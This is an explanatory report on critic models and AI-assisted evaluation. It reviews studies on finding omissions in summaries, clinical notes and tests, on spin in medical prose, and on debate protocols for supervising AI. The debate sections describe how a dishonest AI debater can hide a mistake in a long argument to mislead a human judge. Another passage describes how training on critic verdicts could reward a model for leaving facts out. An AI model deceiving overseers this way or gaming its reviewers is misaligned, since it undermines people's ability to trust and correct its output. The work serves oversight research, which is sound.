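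The critic learned by imitating critiques that raters had written, including about 15,000 for summaries of this kind. In the main experiment, raters read a passage of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the critic's critiques, sorted by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness, and could copy any of them into their lists.

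The model wrote some of the summaries, and people doing the task honestly wrote others. For a third set, people wrote misleading summaries with a planted flaw. They either contradicted the passage or left out an important detail, aiming for a severe flaw that readers would overlook. The writers recorded the flaw and later checked whether the other raters had found it.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
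|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Across all the summaries, raters who saw the critic's comments found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the comments were about missing content, and so was the largest part of the increase in flaws found.

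The result for planted flaws is the most convincing, because the writer had recorded what the raters needed to find. Raters working alone missed 73% of these flaws, and help raised detection by 18 percentage points:

(0.45 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.25

So the critiques helped raters find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed. In the earlier model of assisted detection, this fraction is *c·a*, the chance that the critic names a flaw and the rater accepts it. The figures combine planted omissions with planted false statements, so they don't give a rate for omissions alone.

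### Why it worked, and what it left open

Two conditions in the study helped critics point out omissions. Raters had the source in front of them, so they could check whether it contained the detail a critic said was missing. The question also set a topic, so a critic could argue that a summary of the story's setting should mention the video game, but not that it should cover every event in the plot.

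For some of the training data, raters had to highlight text to support each critique. They highlighted text in the source passage for critiques about missing content, and in the summary for critiques about inaccuracy or poor writing. An omission therefore had a definite location in the source but not in the answer. The critic had also learned from the same pool of raters it was helping, so its critiques probably reflected their views on what a summary should mention.

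Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective way to judge the quality of a summary or critique, and that raters may have trusted the critic too much. Some of the extra flaws raters found were nitpicks, and minor flaws increased the most, though raters also found more major and critical ones. The lower ratings show that critiques changed people's opinions of the summaries, but not that the new opinions were more accurate.

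Raters agreed about 75% of the time when they compared two critiques, no more than when they compared two summaries. Critic assistance depends on critiques being easier to judge than answers, and this agreement rate is no evidence that they were. The task was also easy enough for people to do in ten minutes or less, so the study provides little evidence about a rater who has an hour to judge a 200-page report.

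### Deleted lines

Later studies test whether models can find omissions without human help. The simplest test asks them to compare two texts. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removes about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and pull requests, then gives models both the original and the shortened version and asks for the missing lines. If the original contains 117, 121, 125 and 129, and the copy contains 117, 125 and 129, the answer is 121. Models don't have to judge what is important, and an ordinary file-comparison program would find every gap.

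The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that listed every line of the original would have perfect recall, but its F1 score would be low because most of those lines weren't missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average score among 14 models, 71.2 out of 100. On pull requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did best but scored only 40.0.

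The models were much better at finding additions than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests. Lines from Harry Potter are unusually easy to spot in a pull request, which probably widens the gap. But marking where each missing line had been also raised the models' scores on deletions, by 35.7% on average.

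Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a gap. This would explain why markers help, but markers also narrow the search, so the experiment doesn't prove the explanation. A critic can't add markers itself, because it would first have to know where the gaps were.

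These scores are old, and as of June 2026 the AbsenceBench website still listed only the original 14 models. Current models may do far better, particularly if they can run a program to compare the files.

### Why a missing item is harder to find

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a model handles omissions that no file comparison could reveal in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave a model a definition, an example sentence and a proposed list of all the words with that meaning, then asked it to correct the list. The right answers came from WordNet, a large database of English words. Some lists were complete, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed.

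| Reviewer | Wrong additions caught | Missing words recovered | False additions proposed per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered more of the missing words, but mostly by proposing many more words. It recovered 37.5% of the two words missing from each list, or 0.75 correct proposals per list on average. If it also made 5.46 false proposals on each incomplete list, only about one proposal in eight would be correct. This somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because WordNet lacks some real synonyms and proposing one of those counts as an error.

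Chen and colleagues' reason for the difference also applies to people. Suppose a list of words meaning "begin" contains "start", "commence" and, wrongly, "continue". A reviewer can look at "continue" and check whether it means "begin". But if "initiate" is missing, the reviewer has to think of it, which means redoing part of the work of writing the list.

Even a reviewer who could judge every word perfectly might not know whether a list of words is complete. The reviewer can remove every wrong entry by checking each one, but can't be sure that nothing is missing without going through all the possible words or having some other guarantee. A reviewer who knew that the full list has seven words could tell that a list of five is incomplete, but not which words it lacks. A reviewer may still happen to notice an omission, but can't be sure that there are no others.

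To separate this problem from uncertainty about synonyms, Chen and colleagues ran another test with exact rules. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. It could find an omission by scanning the 15 words. It caught 94.3% of wrong additions and 63.6% of missing words, but it also proposed removals from 64.0% of correct lists and additions to 54.4% of them. Its catch rate therefore exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrong additions and 9 for missing words, and the 9-point difference could have been due to chance.

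The subtraction is harsh because the model got credit only for naming a word that was really missing, while any word it added to a correct list counted as a false alarm. In a related task, where the models wrote the lists themselves, letting GPT-5.1 reason first raised its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.98, presumably because the rule was exact and the model could check the words one at a time.

If reviewers catch additions more easily than omissions, each round of review will remove some wrong entries but leave most of the gaps, so precision will rise while recall hardly changes. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in answer keys for school tests, where the diagnosed errors included 316 omissions and 33 wrong additions. The exact ratio is unreliable because the system that diagnosed the errors repeated its own verdict on failed items only 25% of the time.

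The same thing could happen when a model is trained on raters' verdicts. If a critic reliably catches an incorrect count of withdrawals but rarely notices when the count is missing, the model gets a better score for leaving the count out than for getting it wrong. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

A word list is very different from a summary. The closest recent evidence on prose is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which studied notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. It cites three human audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

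The researchers built pairs of notes that differed in one fact. In some pairs they removed a fact that the transcript established, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, and in others they added or altered one. Models acting as judges read the transcript and each note separately. The main measure was how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its intact copy, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%.

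Eight versions of the judge scored 79–94% on added or altered facts but 50–63% on omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. In one version, the share flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3% for notes with an omission and from 8.9% to 31.8% for complete notes. These judges had to answer without reasoning first, so a current model might do better if given time to reason.

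The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best method still caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues use one of the tested judges in their own production evaluations, so they may have a commercial interest in better methods.

The study also found that a fact can be only partly missing. In the intact notes, 32% of facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers removed a fact's main statement but left another mention, the best of the eight judges did little better than guessing. Whether this counts as an omission depends on the reader. A doctor who looks for allergies under "Allergies" may miss one that appears only in the patient's history.

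People may not share the models' weakness at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, a critic will help a rater less with finding omissions than with finding false statements, even though the rater misses most of both.

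The results seem to conflict with the 2022 study, in which a much older model helped people find missing content, but the models had different jobs. The judges had to tell incomplete notes from complete ones, while the critic only had to suggest several possible flaws for people to check. A critic can do that usefully even if it is poor at telling whether an answer is complete. The older critic had also been trained on thousands of human critiques. Most of the summaries it reviewed had flaws, whereas Fox and colleagues removed a single fact from notes that were otherwise nearly complete.

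As with code, suggestions are worth showing only if raters can reject the bad ones with little effort, which is easier with a short passage than with a long report.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Omissions also cause trouble when models write tests for code, because the set of programs that the tests accept can leave out correct ones.

Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests from descriptions of 164 programming problems, then ran the tests on 1,560 programs that had passed a much more thorough test set. The tests written by four sizes of Qwen2.5 accepted only 19–42% of these correct programs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1's tests accepted 36% and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's acceptance rate from 49% to 79% but didn't help GPT-5.1.

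The Qwen models' tests caught at least 94% of wrong programs but also rejected a great deal of correct behavior, so they were far from complete in the sense used earlier for test oracles. A developer who checked only how many wrong programs they caught would have thought them excellent.

However, programs were missing from the accepted set because the tests contained mistakes, not because the models had simply forgotten to include something. Of the 164 sets of tests that one model wrote, 70% ran normally but rejected the reference solution because their expected results were wrong. Others required behavior that wasn't in the description. The missing programs are therefore weaker evidence about omissions in prose than the clinical notes are.

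Code also makes the problem easy to find. A developer can run the tests on a program already known to be correct and discard any set that rejects it. For the Qwen models, this left only 20–39% of the sets, but those rejected about 5% or less of the other correct programs. The remaining sets did somewhat worse on programs by unrelated models, though still far better than unfiltered tests. Evaluators of prose seldom have an answer that everyone accepts as correct.

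### Three kinds of omission

An omission is something an answer needed to include but didn't. A rater can always read the answer to learn what it includes, so how hard an omission is to find and prove depends mainly on where the requirements come from.

**Omission against a source.** *R* is the part of a particular document that the answer needed to report. The missing withdrawals are one example. The source proves that the fact exists, and because it is finite, a critic can check it item by item. Deciding which facts belong in the summary still takes judgment. Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of the same clinical details and found almost no agreement beyond chance (kappa 0.18). Two other models, given written grading rules, reached 0.66 on a different set of details.

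Some researchers avoid that judgment by comparing an answer with a person's summary of the same source. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to summaries of conversations. In one conversation, two friends worry that a third is depressed, and one of them plans to ask another friend, a psychologist, for advice. The model's summary mentioned a friend but left out that the friend was a psychologist. At least 70% of summaries by the pre-trained models of the time lacked something that the person's summary contained.

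A person's summary can be a poor standard, though. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes by clinicians against the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one important discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy in the larger of the study's two collections. A critic that finds a real omission in an AI's note would get no credit if the clinician had left out the same fact.

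**Omission against an explicit list.** Here someone has written *R* down in advance. If the official's instructions require every summary to state a drug's benefits and harms, a rater can see that the harms are missing without opening the trial report. A request can also serve as a list, as in the earlier example of deleting records "and their backups".

In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) used such lists to compare models' answers in English and Bengali. Before running any model, Roy fixed what a good answer to each of 157 tasks had to include. One task asks what to do first when a computer's files suddenly have strange extensions and won't open. A good answer has to tell the user to disconnect the computer from the network and leave the affected files alone. One model's Bengali answer never mentioned disconnecting, and it suggested a repair that could destroy evidence.

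Given the list, a model judge and a human reviewer agreed on whether a critical item was missing in 79 of 81 cases. This is far better than the results on clinical notes, but the judge had an easier task because someone had already decided what to look for. The models rarely left out a critical item altogether in either language. The two smaller models did worse in Bengali because their answers more often covered an item wrongly or inadequately, which a count of omissions would not have shown. Similarly, if the drug summary added that "some patients stopped treatment", it would mention withdrawals but still leave out that far more of them were on the drug.

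A list can be incomplete too. If the official's instructions forget to ask about harms, every summary that leaves out the withdrawals will pass.

**Omission against an open standard of relevance.** Here *R* is whatever a good answer would include, which nobody has written down or limited to one source. A critic might object that the drug summary doesn't mention a cheaper treatment, an earlier trial with a worse result, or the cost of treating everyone at risk. None of these is in the trial report, and a rater could never be sure that nothing else is missing.

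The table shows what counts as an omission in each study and who looks for it.

| Study | What defines an omission | Who looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | A passage and a topic | People, with or without a critic |
| Fu and colleagues | The original text | Models |
| Fox and colleagues | Facts in a transcript | Models |
| Zou and colleagues | A person's summary of the source | A program, with people checking a sample |
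| Roy | A list for each task | A model, with a person checking a sample |
| Chen and colleagues, word lists | A word database or an exact rule | Models |

Only the 2022 study measures whether a critic helps people find omissions, and it covers only omissions that can be checked against a source. The experiment with synonyms comes closest to an open standard, because the reviewer has to think of the missing words, but the researchers still had a fixed list of answers.

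*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in models' open-ended answers to 60 clinical scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4. These answers are closer to what people ask of a chatbot. In one scenario, GPT-5.2's answer scored 4.0, while five other models' answers scored between 1.0 and 2.0. These scores suggest that models can omit very different amounts of important information when answering the same question, but they don't show whether a critic could help a rater notice the omissions.

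A critic can still give evidence for an omission of this kind, for example by quoting the earlier trial. The rater can then confirm that the trial exists and that the summary doesn't mention it. But the rater can't tell from the quotation whether a three-sentence summary needed to include the trial, because that depends on what the official wants the summary for.

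## Misleading emphasis and weak arguments in prose

The drug-trial summary has two flaws besides the missing withdrawals. It opens with the faster recovery and says only that hospital admissions "were also recorded", without mentioning that this main outcome hardly differed between the groups. It then concludes from a small gain on one measure that the drug "should therefore be offered to everyone at risk".

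A critic can quote a passage that has misleading emphasis or a weak argument, so the rater can easily find it. The rater will have more difficulty deciding how misleading the emphasis is, or how much evidence a recommendation needs.

### When every sentence is true

A very good critique of the emphasis might read:

Hospital admissions, the trial's main outcome, were almost equal, at 30 of 200 patients on the drug and 31 of 200 on placebo. The summary opens with a secondary outcome and says only that admissions "were also recorded". The official may conclude that the drug passed the trial's main test.

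The rater can check the first two sentences against the report in about a minute. The third is a prediction about a reader, which nothing in the report can confirm. Two competent raters could accept all the figures and still disagree. One may hold that a summary of a trial must always state the main result, while another may think that this official cares most about how long people are ill, and that the sentence about admissions is useless but not misleading.

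A critic can also overcorrect, for example by writing that the drug "does not prevent hospital admissions", which is more than the trial showed. With 200 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7.5 percentage points fewer admissions on the drug to 6.5 points more, so the drug might still cut admissions by almost half.

Checking the summary one sentence at a time would not reveal the problem. The sentences about recovery and admissions are both true, and the last one is a recommendation, with no figure to check. But readers also draw conclusions from order and wording. They expect the most important result first, and "also recorded" makes admissions sound like a minor measurement. If the summary began "The drug made almost no difference to hospital admissions, the trial's main outcome", the official would probably view the drug differently, even with the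 sentence about recovery unchanged.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the same problem in experiments where two people argued for opposite answers and a judge chose between them. A dishonest debater could make several correct claims that together misled the judge. The opponent had to pick one claim to dispute, but none was false. The solution was to let the opponent dispute whether the claims together supported the answer. A critic also needs to be able to comment on the answer as a whole.

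### Spin in medical reports

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, whether or not the writer intends it. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of trials whose main outcome showed no significant effect. Of the abstracts, 48% had spin in their conclusions, and 14% had a results section that focused on significant secondary outcomes, much as the drug summary does.

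Spin affects experts' judgment, though not by much. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a randomized trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin. They rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a 0–10 scale when the abstract had spin (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous, so they may have noticed a problem and still been too favorable.

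Spin has a larger effect on patients. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) used 30 news stories with spin and a rewritten version of each without it. Each of 900 people, nearly all patients, read one version of one story and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, again from 0 to 10.

| Research in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
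|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0–2.3) |
| Early trials without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) |
| Later randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4–3.2) |

These differences probably overstate the effect of ordinary spin. When several stories covered the same study, the researchers picked the one with the most spin. They also added warnings to the rewritten versions, such as a note that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of removing spin and adding warnings.

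### How language models handle spin

A critic needs to notice spin and to resist it, and these turn out to be separate abilities. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from the trial with cancer researchers. Each pair reported the same study with and without spin. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%.

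When the researchers asked only how beneficial the treatment was, spin raised the models' ratings far more than it had raised the experts', even for models that were good at detecting spin.

| What the model had to do | Average rise in benefit rating due to spin |
|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 |
| Rate it after seeing its own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| Rate it after seeing the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 |
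| Look for spin first, then rate the benefit | 1.14 |
| Cancer researchers, for comparison | 0.71 |

A general request for flaws may not be enough, so anyone using a critic on summaries should ask it about emphasis directly. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. Some of the rise was also reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts did not always contain the same facts as the originals. One added the death rates in both groups.

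That abstract also shows how hard it is to write a neutral version. In the original, treatment A "was as effective as" its comparator, and in the rewrite it "was not more effective". The estimated rate of disease progression was 8% lower with treatment A, but the data were compatible with anything from 26% lower to 14% higher. Strictly, the trial established neither statement, and two careful raters could disagree about which was fairer.

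In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types, and got much better detection on the same 60 cancer abstracts. The model flagged every abstract with spin and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It then flagged 44.6% of 663 psychiatry abstracts. If its error rates were the same there, about 39% of those abstracts would actually contain spin.

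High scores on these 60 abstracts may not carry over to new text. Both of the rewritten abstracts that Yun and colleagues print conclude that the treatment "was not more effective than" the alternative, and a model could score well by recognizing that phrase. Average accuracy fell to 60% on 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. GPT-4o may have left some spin in, in which case some answers marked wrong could have been right.

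Models also repeat spin when they summarize. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models write plain-language summaries of the cancer abstracts, then had three models rate the treatments from those summaries. Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. No people read the summaries, so we don't know how much they would mislead patients.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to see whether the models added exaggeration of their own. They looked for three changes: dropping the limits on whom a result applied to, moving from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One paper reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide had improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people at particular doses. A model's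 summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Broad conclusions were more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B than in the original abstracts, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. For Claude models the difference ranged from about zero to 20 points. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in models' summaries as in specialists' summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

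Peters and Chin-Yee could count these changes because they are mostly matters of grammar, but grammar is an imperfect guide to whether a summary misleads. They counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, though many readers would see nothing wrong with it. The flaw in the drug summary, which turned a finding into a recommendation, was the rarest of the three changes in the older models and appeared in no more than 5% of their summaries.

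### Asking readers what they concluded

An evaluator can partly test whether the summary's emphasis is misleading by asking people who have read only the summary what the trial found, then comparing their answers with the report. Suppose 40 people read the drug summary and another 40 read a version that opens with the main result. Both groups answer the question "Did the trial show that the drug reduces hospital admissions?", with "the summary doesn't say" as an option. If 18 people in the first group say yes and only 4 in the second do, the original wording misled some readers.

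The question put to readers needs a right answer. Boutron and colleagues asked how likely a treatment was to help, which has no single correct score, so their results show that wording changes beliefs but not which belief is accurate. The question can also suggest an idea to readers, since someone who had never thought about admissions may guess that they fell when asked about them. The evaluator still has to decide how many misled readers make a summary unacceptable.

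Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, ran a version of this test with models as the readers. They gave the models text from the abstracts of 250 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its main outcome. Two of the researchers first answered independently and agreed on 97.2% of the trials. OpenAI's o1 was right 92% of the time when given only the conclusions and 97% when given the whole abstract.

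The model o1 judged ten trials successful from the conclusions but unsuccessful from the full abstract. In six, the conclusions never mentioned the main outcome. One reported an improvement that occurred only in a subgroup, and another mixed main and secondary outcomes without saying which was which. In the last two, o1 had mistaken the comparison treatment for the one under test, which a doctor would be unlikely to do. The test therefore picks out passages for a person to read, some of which will be harmless.

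Models cost less to use than human readers, but Yun and colleagues' results suggest that some models react to spin more strongly than people do. An evaluator who uses models as readers should confirm a sample of their results with human readers.

A narrower check compares the outcome a text reports with the one the trial set out to measure. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested small open models on 2,496 pairs of outcomes. "Glycaemic control" counts as a match for a standard blood sugar measure, but "systolic BP" is too narrow to match "blood pressure". Three models voting together were right 90% of the time, but 79% of the pairs did not match, so a program that always answered "no match" would have been right 79% of the time. When the models explained their verdicts, about one explanation in ten contained something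 made up, so a rater who sees such an explanation should check the two outcomes directly, which takes only a moment.

### What the "therefore" needs

The argument in the drug summary calls for a different kind of critique:

> The recommendation does not follow from the result. Symptoms lasted 0.9 days less in people who were already ill. That does not show that the drug helps people who are only at risk, or that recovering a day sooner is worth the side effects and the cost.

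The rater can confirm the 0.9 days and check who took part in the trial, but must then decide what "at risk" means. The trial studied the wrong group if the phrase means people who might catch the illness, but it may have studied the right one if the phrase means patients who are ill and might get worse. The rater must also weigh a day of illness against the harms. One doctor may think a day is reason enough to offer a drug that patients can stop taking, while another may think one extra withdrawal for every 18 patients is too many.

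An argument can go wrong in several ways, and some are much easier to prove than others.

| Flaw | Example | How a rater can check it |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Fewer patients stopped taking the drug than the placebo" | Find the figures: 14 stopped on the drug and 3 on placebo |
| Invalid step | "Everyone admitted was over 60, so everyone over 60 was admitted" | Imagine a patient of 70 who stayed at home |
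| Missing premise | "Patients recovered sooner, so everyone at risk should get the drug" | Write out the assumption and ask whether it is true |
| Weak support | "One trial found faster recovery, so the drug speeds recovery" | Judge how much one trial can show |

Proving that a premise is false can be as easy as proving that a program has a bug, if the source is at hand. A step in an argument is invalid if its conclusion could be false even when its premises are true. A single imagined case can prove this, much as one failing input proves a bug, and the rater needs no medical knowledge to follow it.

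A missing premise is less clear-cut, because a generous reader can fix almost any argument by adding an assumption. In the drug summary, the assumption is that recovering a day sooner is worth the harms and costs for everyone at risk. If a critic states this assumption, the rater has a specific claim to accept or reject, though the rater may also decide that the writer could reasonably take it for granted.

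Weak support is a matter of degree, and two raters can disagree about a conclusion even when they agree on the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule shows why:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose two raters agree that a trial's strength as evidence that a drug works is 3. The first rater, who initially gave the drug a 30% chance of working, ends at 56%. The second started at 60% and ends at 82%. If a recommendation requires 75% confidence, only the second rater will accept it. A critic could help by naming a second trial, but more argument about the first won't resolve their disagreement.

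### Long arguments with a hidden mistake

In a three-sentence summary, the rater can at least see which step is in dispute. But Barnes and Christiano found that in a long argument, neither side may be able to identify the faulty step, even when both know the conclusion is wrong. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems defend different answers, breaking each disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one a human judge can decide. In these experiments, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. Debate depends on the honest debater finding the opponent's mistake, much as critic-assisted evaluation depends on the critic to find mistakes.

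Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without revealing them, and finding them may take far more computing power than either debater has. A dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors into sections and claims that each one contains no factors. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which.

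This example is artificial, since a judge could learn to distrust that type of argument. Barnes and Christiano describe a more general method for ordinary questions. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater supports that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Before long, the argument probably contains a false claim that sounds like the true ones.

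The honest debater can then say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart. Checking steps at random seldom finds a lone mistake, just as random inputs seldom expose a rare bug. Random checking is useful only for arguments whose conclusions stay correct unless many steps are wrong.

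### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

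A simplified example shows why hiding a mistake stops paying. Suppose a wrong argument rests on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, and it wins or loses points according to how far the estimate was from the truth. Nine times in ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is:

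0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The full protocol also rewards the prover for correctly spotting inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities in successive rounds. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once the estimator, or the human judge at the end, gives the right answer.

The proof that honesty wins depends on several assumptions. The prover must know the answers to the claims it puts forward. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about individual claims must not have a large effect on the conclusion:

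Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any single claim is wrong

An argument with a low ρ (rho) is sturdy. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 support it, 17 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50.

The prover loses if every available argument for its conclusion is unstable, even if the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this to avoid being fooled. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain-language account, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples and that it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving added that the two systems must have similar abilities, because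 a much stronger prover could hide mistakes from the estimator, and that systematic bias in the human judges could also undermine the method.

The later protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the role of stability more explicit by letting the second debater win if it shows that an argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the second debater picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. If each step has a ρ of 4 and the debate lasts three rounds, a single debate about a false conclusion has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim. About 190 repetitions would raise the chance of this happening at least once to 95%. With 99 claims at each step, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims. The guarantee holds for each question separately, while the 2025 protocol's holds only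 on average, but both protocols cover the same set of problems.

These results are mathematical and give little evidence about how well raters would handle real debates. They do suggest a kind of critique that a rater can check without having to find a mistake. For example, a critic could write that if the 0.9-day difference were due to chance, nothing else in the summary would support the drug recommendation. The rater can confirm this by crossing out the first sentence of the summary and reading the rest. But a fragile argument may still be correct, so the rater should treat such a critique as a reason to examine that one result more closely, not as proof of an error.

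### How scientists rate models' critiques of papers

Academic papers involve both long arguments and choices about emphasis, and experts have rated models' critiques of them in detail. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, including ones based on Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

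All three AI reviewers scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure. The scientists were also more likely to find the AI reviewers' accurate criticisms significant and well supported. No human reviewer mentioned 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised, but the AI reviewers repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did. A second AI critic may therefore add less than a second person would.

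This is good evidence that models can write sound criticisms of difficult prose. An earlier test was much less encouraging. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) had Gemini Pro comment on 246 information systems articles and found its reflections consistent but "hardly insightful". The two studies used different fields and measures, so they don't show how much of the gap in results comes from better models.

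The scientists already knew the field but still spent an average of about nine and a half minutes checking each criticism. The study rated only the criticisms, so it doesn't show whether reading them would help someone judge a paper more accurately.

Some of the scientists' three questions are harder to settle than others. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sort reviewers' criteria by how much evidence is available at the time of review. They consider completeness of reporting relatively reliable, because a reviewer can check it in the manuscript. Technical soundness is in between, since deep errors may emerge only later. For significance, novelty and clarity, they argue that no reliable right answer exists yet. On this view, a high rating for significance shows that an expert found the criticism important, but another might reasonably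 disagree.

### Checkable prose and diffuse code

A rater can check some claims about prose, not just claims about code. If an essay misquotes a speech, the rater can compare the quotation with the transcript. If the drug summary said that 14% of patients had stopped treatment, the rater could divide 14 by 200 and get 7%. Either check is quicker than setting up most programs, and almost everyone would accept the result.

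Some faults in code are as hard to settle as weaknesses in an essay. For example, Meta's code reviewer reported duplicated logic, and deciding whether it matters requires a judgment about the project's future. Programmers disagree about such faults for the same reasons that doctors disagree about the drug recommendation.

Code can even have mistakes that nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a proposed change that puts all the logic for a task into one enormous Python function. A reviewer can be nearly certain that it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and its author may not be able to either. But someone can still run the function on a few hundred inputs, and one wrong result would prove it faulty even if nobody finds the bug. A rater who suspects a mistake in a 40-page policy argument usually has to find the faulty step, or a fact that contradicts the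 conclusion, to give anyone else a reason to agree.

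## How to test a critic on prose before relying on it

The most direct evidence that a critic can help outside code comes from a test of CriticGPT on "flawless" ChatGPT answers, most of which were not code. Raters who saw its critiques substantially lowered their ratings for 24% of the answers in which it had reported a problem, compared with 6% in a second rating without critiques.

How much CriticGPT raised detection overall depends on how many answers it flagged, which McAleese and colleagues don't report. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, raters using it would have marked down 6% of all answers (0.25 × 0.24), the same as raters without it. It would still have saved them a lot of work, because they would have reviewed only a quarter as many answers. If it flagged half, they would have marked down 12%.

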